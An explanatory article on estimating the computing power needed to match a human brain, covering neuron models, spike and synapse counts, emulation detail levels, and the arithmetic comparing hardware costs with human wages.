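# Brain-equivalent computing power and the cost of replacing human labour with AI

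## Comparing a brain with a computer: the quantities and the calculation

Brain-equivalent computing power is the amount of computation a machine would need to do what a human brain does. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) multiply it by the price of computing to estimate the hourly cost of hardware that could, with the right software, do a person's thinking. They can then compare that cost with the person's wage. Employers have a reason to prefer the hardware once it costs less than the worker.

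The arithmetic takes a few lines, but the inputs are hard to estimate, since careful authors disagree about them by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Neurons are cells that pass electrical and chemical signals to one another. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and a long axon that carries signals away. When the voltage across the cell's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon to endings that are separated by a very thin gap from other neurons, usually from their dendrites. Each such junction is a synapse. A spike arriving there can release chemicals called neurotransmitters, which cross the gap and raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage, making it more or less likely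 to spike.

Modellers usually summarise the strength of a synapse's effect on the receiving neuron in one number, the synaptic weight. These weights change with experience, and those changes are a large part of learning. The textbook picture leaves out a good deal. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, lists other candidate mechanisms, including chemical signals that diffuse through whole groups of cells, non-neuronal cells called glia, and direct electrical junctions between neurons. Most calculations still start from spikes and synapses.

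The brain has roughly 10¹¹ (a hundred billion) neurons. Most papers give the figure as 86 billion, which is less certain than its popularity suggests. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traced it to a 2009 paper by Azevedo and colleagues, who had counted the cells in four male brains and found between 79 and 95 billion neurons in each. A sample of four puts the average only somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. A second team, in Roberto Lent's group, later applied the same technique to five elderly women's brains and got an average of 67 billion. Lent still defends the usual number in a reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). The disagreement hardly matters for this calculation, because the two averages differ by less than a third and few other inputs are nearly that precise.

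The human brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, or 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. This tenfold range carries over to any estimate of the brain's computing power that uses the synapse count.

The whole brain runs on about 20 watts; most of the values Carlsmith found lie between 10 and 20. According to *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's background activity, the brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses 20% of the body's energy, and switching from rest to a task often raises its energy use by less than 5%. Most AI systems run on graphics processing units (GPUs). The V100, a GPU that Carlsmith used as a benchmark in 2020, draws 300 watts.

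### What FLOP/s measure

Computers differ in how many operations they perform per second, how much data they can store, and how fast they can move it. Comparisons with the brain mostly use the number of operations per second. Computers store floating-point numbers in a format like scientific notation, as digits multiplied by a power of some base. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers, and FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second. The V100 performs up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost around $10,000 in 2020. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, performs around 4×10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

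A brain compute estimate is a number of FLOP/s that would be enough to do what a human brain does, given the right software. It does not require the brain to perform floating-point arithmetic, and Carlsmith assumes only that enough FLOPs could produce the same performance. Treating a spike's arrival at a synapse as one multiplication is a modeller's choice. *More than MACs* (2025), a paper on brain-inspired engineering, does this to compare the energy efficiency of brains and chips, but calls it "undoubtedly reductive".

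Carlsmith also assumes that the computer has enough memory and fast enough connections to keep its arithmetic units busy. Real machines often fall short. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, the synaptic weights would have needed 10,000 terabytes, more memory than the machine had, so the program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. A buyer therefore cannot tell from FLOP/s alone which computer would do the job.

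### What "matching a brain" can mean

Carlsmith counts a machine as matching the brain if it can turn the same inputs into equally good outputs, which is what matters to an employer who wants the work done. Carlsmith's examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it, and reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature*, within a week, as well as an average peer reviewer would. This definition does not require consciousness or personal identity. If a job also needs hands, the estimate covers only the brain's share of the work.

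A neuroscientist may want a much stricter standard. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as its target without necessarily reproducing its internal workings, while an emulation produces them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

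The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends heavily on the level of detail chosen. In Carlsmith's summary, the estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) run from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of populations of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. An AI system that does a lawyer's work doesn't need molecular detail. It need not even be a simulation in the sense just given, since it has no particular brain to copy. Task performance is therefore the relevant standard for comparison with wages, and the demands of emulation matter only if copying the tissue turns out to be the only way to get the work done.

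Many writers refer instead to the FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain, as though a brain had a definite FLOP/s rating. Carlsmith explains the problem with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. The only example you can study is a nearby bridge. If it is brick, you can count the bricks. If it is steel, you can try to estimate how many bricks would do the same job. Perhaps you conclude that 100,000 would be enough. You then know that the minimum is no higher than 100,000, but you don't know how much lower it is, because studying one bridge doesn't show you the fewest bricks a bridge could need.

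Brick bridges are possible, but nobody can say how many bricks are *equivalent* to the steel bridge without first saying in what respect the two should be alike. Carlsmith finds the same problem in asking how much computing power is equivalent to a brain. If "equivalent" means the fewest FLOP/s that would do the brain's tasks by any method, an example brain cannot reveal the number, just as the steel bridge cannot reveal how many bricks a brick bridge needs. If the machine must also work in a brain-like way, somebody has to say how brain-like, and any particular answer looks arbitrary. A third option is the FLOP/s of a system that engineers could realistically find through training, but that depends on which kinds of training find which kinds of system. Other analogies with man-made computers either reduce to one of these ideas or have their own problems.

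The term "brain-equivalent" is still used as a convention. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) measures the computing capacity of whole civilisations in brain-equivalents of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, give or take a factor of ten. It states that the unit is a yardstick, not a claim that this many FLOP/s would reproduce a mind.

A sound estimate of the brain's computing power therefore gives an amount that is enough, but not necessarily the minimum. If the estimate were 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a machine a thousand times slower might also be enough. Evolution had to build the brain from living cells, inside a skull and on a limited food supply, and engineers face different constraints. Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith's project, expected that for some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and also use most of its resources. If so, the brain would also provide evidence about the minimum,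 but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim. Without it, a price derived from the brain is an upper limit, and more efficient software could undercut a wage sooner.

### Hardware, software and training

Enough computing power cannot replace a worker unless developers also know what to compute. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that no simulated worm behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations, and in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues could point only to models that reproduce specific behaviours. Computing power was hardly the obstacle, since by their account a single GPU can now simulate an entire nervous system of insect size. Modellers lacked knowledge of what to compute. In machine learning, training supplies that knowledge, and it takes far more computation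 than running the finished system (inference). The image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. Machines also need more data than people do. *Hostages* (2026) estimates that a person takes in 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood, compared with some 10¹³ words or word fragments for the largest networks. Estimates of brain compute cover only running. That suits a comparison with wages, because the developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every copy, whereas running costs recur by the hour, as a wage does.

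### The calculation in four steps

Attempts to quantify the brain's computing power go back at least to the mathematician John von Neumann in 1958. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted the rising power of computers against a fixed estimate for the brain to forecast when the two would cross. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap machines to match the brain in the 2020s. Sandberg and Bostrom, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replaced the single estimate with several, one for each level of detail. The research group AI Impacts added a comparison between the hourly price of computing and human wages. Carlsmith, writing for the funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts, focused on the brain estimate and did not make the wage comparison.

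Grace (2015) goes through the whole sequence in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, an early AI Impacts post. With Kurzweil's figure for the brain, the sequence runs as follows.

1. **Estimate the brain's compute.** Kurzweil proposed 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which Grace treated as roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.
2. **Price it by the hour.** In 2015 the use of one FLOP/s for one hour cost about $10⁻¹³, so the brain's worth of hardware cost about $1,000 an hour.
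3. **Compare the price with a wage.** For a worker who costs $100 an hour, the break-even price is $100, and the hardware was ten times too expensive. That factor of ten is the hardware cost gap.
4. **Project the price.** Grace took computing to be getting ten times cheaper about every four years. On that trend the gap would close in 2019.

Let B be the brain compute estimate in FLOP/s, p the price of one FLOP/s for an hour, and w the hourly wage. The hardware cost gap is G = B × p / w. If price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, grows by a factor R each year, the gap closes after T = log G / log R years. A negative T means the gap has already closed.

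AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) does the same calculation with purchase prices. A worker at $100 an hour, employed around the clock for the three years that a computer typically lasts, would cost $2.6 million. AI Impacts put the brain at between 10¹⁶ and 3.4×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so hardware would have to deliver between 4×10⁹ and 1.3×10¹¹ FLOP/s per dollar to match that cost. Cheap hardware in 2017 delivered between 3×10⁸ and 3×10¹⁰. If price-performance improves by 16% a year, T is between −14 and 41 years. The growth rate matters as much as the estimate for the brain. AI Impacts' range for the growth rate went up to 78% a year, which would cut the 41 years to between ten and eleven.

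Because T depends on a logarithm, an error in the brain estimate affects the date less than the price. If B is ten times too low, the hourly cost is ten times too low, but the date is only four years too early on Grace's trend, or more than fifteen years too early at 16% a year. Across the estimates Grace considered, the price of a brain's worth of hardware in 2015 ranged from $3 an hour to $1 trillion an hour, and the date at which it would match a $100 wage ranged from about 2009 to 2055.

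The threshold in the third step is also open to dispute. Moravec thought that humanlike machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000, but Grace could not see why the price had to be that low. A $1,000 machine that did useful work for 40 hours a week over a few years would cost about $0.16 an hour and could earn at least several hundred times that. Grace expected somebody to build such a machine by the time it cost about $1 million. On the price trend of the day, raising the threshold from $1,000 to $1 million brought the crossing forward by more than a decade.

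## Estimating brain compute by counting neurons, synapses and spikes

The most common way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count the signals that pass between its cells and assign each one a cost in FLOPs. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method. It assumes that whatever happens inside a cell can affect a person's performance only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that sends the right signals can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry. The total has four parts:

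total FLOP/s = spikes arriving at synapses + neurons firing + learning + other signalling

### Spikes arriving at synapses

Each spike reaches all of the neuron's outgoing synapses, so the number of arrivals per second is the number of synapses multiplied by the average firing rate, which Carlsmith puts at 0.1 to 1 spike per second:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second

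Many older estimates assumed a much higher firing rate, often around 100 spikes per second. Neurons can fire that fast, but their average rate is lower. Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶, which Grace used to price the brain in 2015, assumes 10¹⁴ connections that can each operate 200 times a second. At Carlsmith's firing rates, the same connections would handle only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes per second.

The best reason to prefer the low rates is that the brain's energy supply is limited. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. Even when he chose every assumption to understate the energy a spike uses, his estimate rose only to 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Electrode recordings often show higher rates, but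 electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire. Still, the experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use rates of 1 to 10, and a true average of 10 would raise the top of the range tenfold.

The simplest estimate is that each spike arriving at a synapse takes one FLOP, which adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. No multiplication is needed, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The addition need not be as precise as a standard FLOP, which uses 32-bit numbers. One study found that synapses store at least 4.7 bits each, which corresponds to about 26 distinguishable strengths, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough.

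A spike's effect on the receiving cell rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 FLOPs to reproduce that curve. Transmission is also partly random. A spike releases neurotransmitter less than 10% of the time at some synapses and more than 90% of the time at others, but a program can imitate this with little computation by drawing random numbers. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOPs for each spike arriving at a synapse covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some room for effects that nobody has identified. At 1 to 100 FLOPs per arrival, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

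### Working out when neurons fire

A synapse needs updating only when a spike arrives, but a neuron's voltage changes all the time, and simulations typically recompute it at least 1,000 times a second. For 10¹¹ neurons, that makes 10¹⁴ updates per second, about as many as there are spike arrivals at synapses, even though synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one. The amount of computation per update depends on the neuron model.

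The **leaky integrate-and-fire** model is one of the simplest. It treats the cell membrane as an electrical circuit that stores charge and slowly leaks it:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I

Here V is the voltage, V_rest its resting value, I the incoming current, R the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how slowly the charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. This takes 4 to 40 FLOPs per simulated millisecond, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The basic integrate-and-fire model does not reproduce some ordinary behaviour. Under a steady input, many cortical neurons fire quickly at first and then slow down, but the model neuron keeps firing at the same rate.

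Eugene Izhikevich's model adds a second variable, u, which tracks the cell's recovery:

dV/dt = 0.04V² + 5V + 140 − u + I
du/dt = a(bV − u)

After each spike, V resets to a value c and u rises by d. A modeller can reproduce slowing, bursts and many other firing patterns by adjusting a, b, c and d. Izhikevich counted 13 FLOPs per millisecond. Zanichelli and colleagues give 10 to 40 for coarse simulations but hundreds or thousands for accurate ones, which need smaller time steps.

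Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley based their 1952 model on measurements of the squid's giant axon. It follows the currents of sodium and potassium ions, plus a leak:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. Each g is the maximum conductance for one current, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n describe how far the channels are open, and each has its own equation with rates that depend on the voltage. The exponentials in those equations take a lot of computation. Izhikevich counted 120 FLOPs for each 0.1-millisecond step, or 1,200 per millisecond.

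All three models represent the whole cell with a single voltage. **Multi-compartment** models divide the dendrites and axon into segments, each with its own voltage and often its own Hodgkin–Huxley channels, with current flowing between neighbouring segments. Some use thousands of segments, though Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five may be enough for many purposes. If each segment needs as much compute as one Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, the compute per cell is proportional to the number of segments.

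The table scales these figures up to a brain of 10¹¹ neurons. It begins with a ReLU, a simple unit common in artificial neural networks, which adds up its inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

| Neuron model | FLOPs per simulated millisecond | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, updated every 10 milliseconds | 0.1 | 10¹³ |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4 to 40 | 4×10¹⁴ to 4×10¹⁵ |
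| Izhikevich | 13 | 1.3×10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | 1.2×10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 5 compartments | 6,000 | 6×10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 1,000 compartments | 1.2 million | 1.2×10²⁰ |

Carlsmith allows between 100 FLOP/s per neuron, the amount needed for the ReLU, and 1,000,000 FLOP/s, roughly the amount needed for a single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model. That again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith considers Izhikevich's model a decent default and expects Hodgkin–Huxley to be more than is necessary.

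Some evidence supports that view. In one review, simplified models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. But the experimenters injected current directly into the cell body in a dish, which bypasses anything the dendrites might do. In another experiment, a model predicted the spikes of neurons in a rat's hippocampus with about 95% accuracy while the animal performed a memory task.

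Work on the crustacean stomach supports simplification in a different way. About 30 neurons there produce the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could produce much the same rhythm. A simulation may therefore not need to match a particular animal's exact values. Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, cautions that most computational models fail to reproduce its smooth transitions between modes of operation.

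The firing budget could also be smaller if programs don't have to recompute every neuron at every step. Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over some period and then compute all its output spikes together. Sarpeshkar's estimate counts a millisecond of Hodgkin–Huxley simulation only when a neuron spikes. At 0.1 to 1 spike per second, that would reduce the Hodgkin–Huxley figure from 10¹⁷ to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴.

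### Learning and other signals

The estimate so far treats synaptic weights as fixed, but a worker must be able to learn. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per arriving spike for learning, the same as his upper figure for transmission. The figure could be less than one if most changes to the weights are slow enough.

The compute needed for learning depends on the learning rule. Hebbian rules strengthen a synapse when the neurons on both sides of it are active together, and take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. In one version, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires some tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens if the order is reversed. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, calculates how each weight should change to reduce the network's error, which takes about as much compute again as running the network.

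Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a more elaborate model that gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't immediately overwrite old ones. Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that it needs 2 to 30 times as much compute as a model with one number per synapse.

Some changes are too rare to matter for the total. Over two weeks, adult mice lose and regrow only 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines, the small protrusions on which many synapses sit. But Carlsmith counts learning among the method's largest uncertainties, because nobody knows which learning rule the brain uses. Konrad Kording, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted, suggested that the brain may adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses, and channels far outnumber synapses.

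Carlsmith adds no compute for any other kind of signalling. Neuropeptides, for example, are a large family of chemical messengers that diffuse slowly and often reach whole groups of cells, and it can take several hundred spikes to release one packet of them. A model can therefore update their effects infrequently and use one value for many neurons.

Electrical synapses are harder to dismiss. Current flows through them continuously, so a program might have to update them at every step. If steps last one millisecond and neurons fire once a second, each electrical synapse would need about a thousand times as many updates as a chemical one. Electrical synapses would then account for most of the updates unless they were about a thousand times rarer. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists seem to treat them as minor, which is a fairly weak reason.

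Transmission, firing and learning thus each come to at most 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and the first two each come to at least 10¹³. The total could reach 3×10¹⁷, but Carlsmith rounds the range to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The agreement among the three ranges gives them only limited support, because Carlsmith acknowledges that the upper and lower figures are neither principled nor fully independent. He started from one FLOP per arriving spike, then checked which complications a margin of ten or a hundred times would cover.

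Sarpeshkar, for example, assumes 2.4×10¹⁴ synapses and a firing rate of 5 spikes per second, which gives 1.2×10¹⁵ spike arrivals per second. At 40 FLOPs per arrival for transmission and 10 for learning, the total is 6×10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Sarpeshkar meant this as a lower bound, but it is near the top of Carlsmith's range, largely because of the higher firing rate and the 40 FLOPs for transmission, which cover the shape of the response.

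### Event-driven and time-based updating

The low figures above depend on an assumption about programming. An event-driven program does nothing at a synapse until a spike arrives. A time-based program updates every synapse at every step, whether or not anything has happened there. With steps of one millisecond, the difference is large:

- **Event-driven:** 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ updates per second
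- **Time-based:** 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 1,000 steps per second = 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second

The ratio is the number of steps per second divided by the firing rate. With one-millisecond steps, it is 1,000 if neurons fire once a second and 10,000 if they fire once every ten seconds. Steps of 0.1 milliseconds make it ten times larger. Almost all the extra work is multiplying weights by zero.

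Updating synapses only when spikes arrive need not make a simulation less accurate. If a synapse's weight stays constant between spikes, there is nothing to update. If the effect of the last spike fades along a known curve, the program can calculate how far it has faded when the next spike arrives. This method is harder to justify if the synapse's internal chemistry keeps changing in ways that affect learning. Programs can also update neurons and synapses differently. A large cortical simulation from IBM in 2009 updated its neurons at every time step and its synapses only when spikes arrived.

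Some estimates are time-based without using the term. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) mentions counting one FLOP for every time a neuron or a connection *could* fire, but then uses Carlsmith's preferred figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, in effect make the time-based assumption too. They estimate the brain's computing power at 86 PFLOPS to 1.72 EFLOPS, or 8.6×10¹⁶ to 1.72×10¹⁸ FLOP/s. They multiply 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs per spike, roughly one for each synapse whose input the neuron adds up, and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second. This assumes that all neurons fire at their maximum rate at the same time, with each neuron limited only by the half a millisecond to a millisecond it needs to recover from each spike.

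By Lennie's figures, a brain could not sustain even two spikes per second per neuron. At 0.1 to 1 spike per second, Ma and Guo's formula gives about 9×10¹² to 9×10¹⁴ FLOP/s, close to Carlsmith's result at one FLOP per spike arriving at a synapse. Ma and Guo's original range makes sense as a theoretical ceiling, but a machine would not need that much computing power to match a working brain.

Their highest figure, 6.24 EFLOPS, is based on memory instead of spikes. They estimate that the brain can store 7.48×10¹⁸ bytes, assume that it processes all of them every 50 milliseconds, and count one FLOP for every three 64-bit numbers (two inputs and one output). The storage estimate assumes that the timing of a neuron's activity carries information down to the Planck time, about 5×10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, and that neurons are arranged in a nested, fractal structure. Without the nesting, the storage estimate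 falls to 8.24×10¹⁵ bytes, and the same formula gives only 7×10¹⁵ FLOP/s. No known neural mechanism approaches Planck-time precision, so the 6.24 EFLOPS figure deserves little weight.

### How the level of detail changes the answer

Sandberg and Bostrom also use a time-based method to estimate the compute needed for whole brain emulation. They multiply the number of elements to simulate by the FLOPs each one needs per time step and by the number of steps per second. All three numbers tend to grow as a model includes more biological detail.

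| Level of detail | What the model follows | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | Neurons, synapses and spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and ion concentrations in segments of each cell | 10²² |
| Metabolome | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | Also the condition of the cell's protein machinery | 10²⁷ |

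These figures are rough. Carlsmith noticed that the first doesn't fit the method used for the others, since 10¹⁵ synapses at 10 FLOPs per step and 1,000 steps per second would come to 10¹⁹. More importantly, the rows estimate different quantities. The spiking-network row and Carlsmith's count describe much the same biology, and they differ mostly because the spiking-network row includes updates to silent synapses. The rows further down the table are for models that simulate the tissue in more detail.

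In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on whole brain emulation, the consensus was that an emulation must go down the table to a level somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome. The compute estimates for those two levels differ by seven orders of magnitude. People who attend such a workshop are not a random sample of neuroscientists.

Zanichelli and colleagues expect that a biophysically detailed model of all 86 billion neurons would need an exascale computer (about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) to run in real time. "Biophysically detailed" evidently covers very different models, since this estimate fits Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with a few compartments each but is four orders of magnitude below Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for electrophysiology.

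Nobody is likely to simulate a brain atom by atom. Atom-level simulations usually cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, while ion channels often take milliseconds or longer to open and close. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to emulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. They expect such simulations to supply measurements for simpler models.

### Reasons the count may be too low

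Experts can reach very different estimates from the same evidence because they start from different defaults. Some start with a simple model that has had some success and want proof that it needs more detail, while others start with the full biology and want proof that a detail can safely be left out. Neuroscience can seldom provide either proof, because nobody knows what task most circuits perform. Carlsmith mostly starts from the simple models, so the case for a higher number deserves careful consideration.

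**Dendrites.** Dendrites can combine inputs in complicated ways and produce their own spikes, but the basic count treats them as wires that carry inputs to the cell body. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as cell bodies. Kurzweil once allowed 1,000 calculations per arriving spike to cover such effects, which gave an upper bound of 10¹⁹ calculations per second.

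Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a reason to expect a smaller increase. Dendrites branch like a tree, which limits how many separate operations they can perform on their inputs. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOPs and passing the sum through a nonlinear function takes perhaps 10 more, or 1,010 in total. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own nonlinear function before the cell body combines the results, the total rises to 1,120. Even with as many branches as inputs, it would rise only about elevenfold.

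This argument assumes that the program already processes every input at every step. In an event-driven program, 1,000 inputs firing once a second deliver about one spike per millisecond, which takes about one FLOP to process. If the neuron also has 100 branches, and each needs a 10-FLOP calculation every millisecond, the branches need 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond, far more than the spikes do. That is still only 10⁶ FLOP/s per neuron, the top of Carlsmith's range for firing, but 1,000 such branches would need ten times as much.

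The most striking evidence for a higher figure comes from a 2020 study by David Beniaguev and colleagues. They trained an artificial neural network to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the voltage and spikes of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers of 128 channels each, and it explained 94.6% of the variation in the voltage. It performed about 10 million multiply-and-add operations per simulated millisecond, or about 2×10¹⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate, 10¹¹ neurons would require about 2×10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

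The difficulty seems to come from NMDA receptors, whose effects depend on voltage and last relatively long. When the researchers removed these effects from the detailed model, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer could imitate it.

Carlsmith finds the result suggestive but gives several reasons not to rely on it. Beniaguev and colleagues describe the size of their network as an upper limit and expect that somebody could find a smaller one. Their network also had to match the voltage and individual spikes very closely, which the brain's tasks may not require. Finally, a system can be hard to predict without being a powerful computer. A hurricane, for example, takes a supercomputer to predict but can't be used as one.

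Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a single living neuron a task that normally requires a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. This test would avoid the last objection. Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could learn such a task, but if one did, it would be strong evidence that 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is too low.

**Glia and chemical signals.** *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* states that the estimate rises by orders of magnitude when it includes dendrites, glia and the slower effects of neuromodulators (chemicals that alter the activity of whole groups of neurons). Carlsmith agrees that glia probably help process information. In zebrafish, star-shaped glia called astrocytes appear to track whether the animal's actions are failing and, if so, trigger a change in behaviour.

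The brain has about as many glia as neurons, according to better counts than those behind the long-held belief that glia outnumbered neurons ten to one. If modelling a glial cell took as much compute as modelling a neuron, including glia would less than double the total. One estimate is that a glial cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. If glia did most of the brain's computing with so little energy, it would be odd for the brain to use so much on neurons. The main complication is that a single human astrocyte may influence some two million synapses.

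Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody yet understands how much neuropeptides contribute to the brain's information processing. Worms that lack particular neuropeptides show many behavioural defects, so these signals clearly matter. But a signal can be essential to behaviour and still take little compute to simulate, if it changes over seconds and affects thousands of cells in the same way. Neuromodulators and neuropeptides would add orders of magnitude to the compute estimate only if they took part in complicated calculations inside individual cells many times a second, which is possible but isn't shown by the known defects.

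**Precise timing.** An owl locates sounds partly by comparing when a sound reaches each ear, and neurons in its auditory system respond to differences of less than ten microseconds. Some simulations of integrate-and-fire networks need time steps of a microsecond to reproduce how the neurons synchronise. If the whole brain needed steps that short, simulating it with even Izhikevich's efficient model would take about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

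The owl may be a special case, and a circuit can achieve high precision by combining many less precise inputs. More generally, much of what brains do probably doesn't depend on the exact timing of each spike. When Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman changed a single spike among millions in a large simulated network, the whole pattern of firing reorganised within half a second, yet real brains constantly undergo random disturbances of that size and continue to work. Chris Eliasmith's simulations recognise digits and predict sequences using steps of one millisecond.

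### Reasons the count may be too high

**Noise and redundancy.** Individual neurons are unreliable, and the neuroscientist Markus Meister thinks this is why the brain often uses many of them to represent one quantity. Computer chips are far more reliable and might not need this redundancy. One study of local networks with thousands of neurons found that about ten variables could describe most of their joint activity. A program that could track those variables directly would need far less computing power than one that simulates every neuron. Carlsmith names this as the first topic he would investigate with more time.

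However, it is too early to lower the compute estimate on these grounds. Laboratory animals usually perform very simple tasks, and their neurons might show more variety in harder ones. Calculating what a network will do next might also require detail that a summary of its past activity leaves out. Noise may be useful too. Some researchers think that randomness helps the brain, and the brain can build a reliable synapse where a circuit needs one by adding sites that release neurotransmitter.

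The mechanistic method may overestimate the brain's compute because it counts at the wrong level of description. A V100 GPU has about 2×10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Someone who knew nothing about computers might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate 2×10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The V100 actually performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Many transistors work together on a single arithmetic operation, and many neurons may likewise work together on a single useful step.

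We cannot infer from this comparison how large the error is for a brain, or even whether the count is too high or too low. If the brain's performance also depends on something other than spikes and weights, a program built only from those would fail no matter how fast it ran, and the count would be too low.

**Evolutionary history.** Early neurons probably did very simple things, such as making an animal move when something touched it. Evolution tends to reuse and recombine existing parts, and human neurons don't look very different from those of much simpler animals. Two of the experts Carlsmith spoke to took this as a reason to doubt that each neuron performs a very complex computation. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter argues nearly the opposite, that evolution works by adding complexity and that a cell that has accumulated mechanisms for hundreds of millions of years may use many of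 them. Carlsmith did not look into the question further, and neither argument yields an estimate of how much computation happens inside a cell.

Some tasks may not need every part of the brain. About 69 billion of the brain's neurons, roughly 80%, are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. A very small number of people have no cerebellum, and some reports describe their intelligence as mildly affected or unaffected. A machine that never has to move could perhaps do without equivalents of most of the brain's neurons.

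Leaving out the cerebellum saves less compute than its neuron count suggests. The cerebellum has about 10% of the brain's mass, uses less than 10% of its energy and may have a similarly small share of its synapses, which account for much of the estimated compute. Carlsmith also wants a figure that covers everything a brain can do, including surgery and calligraphy. An employer who only needs software written could accept a narrower machine, but leaving out the cerebellum would reduce the estimate by at most a factor of five, and only if neuron firing dominated the total compute.

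## Checking the estimate against the retina, the visual cortex and the brain's energy use

Counting spikes and synapses gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If the brain does much of its computing in some other way, counting them more carefully would not reveal the error. Estimates made by other methods are therefore useful even when they are rough. Some start from a part of the brain whose job software can already do, and others from the brain's limited energy supply.

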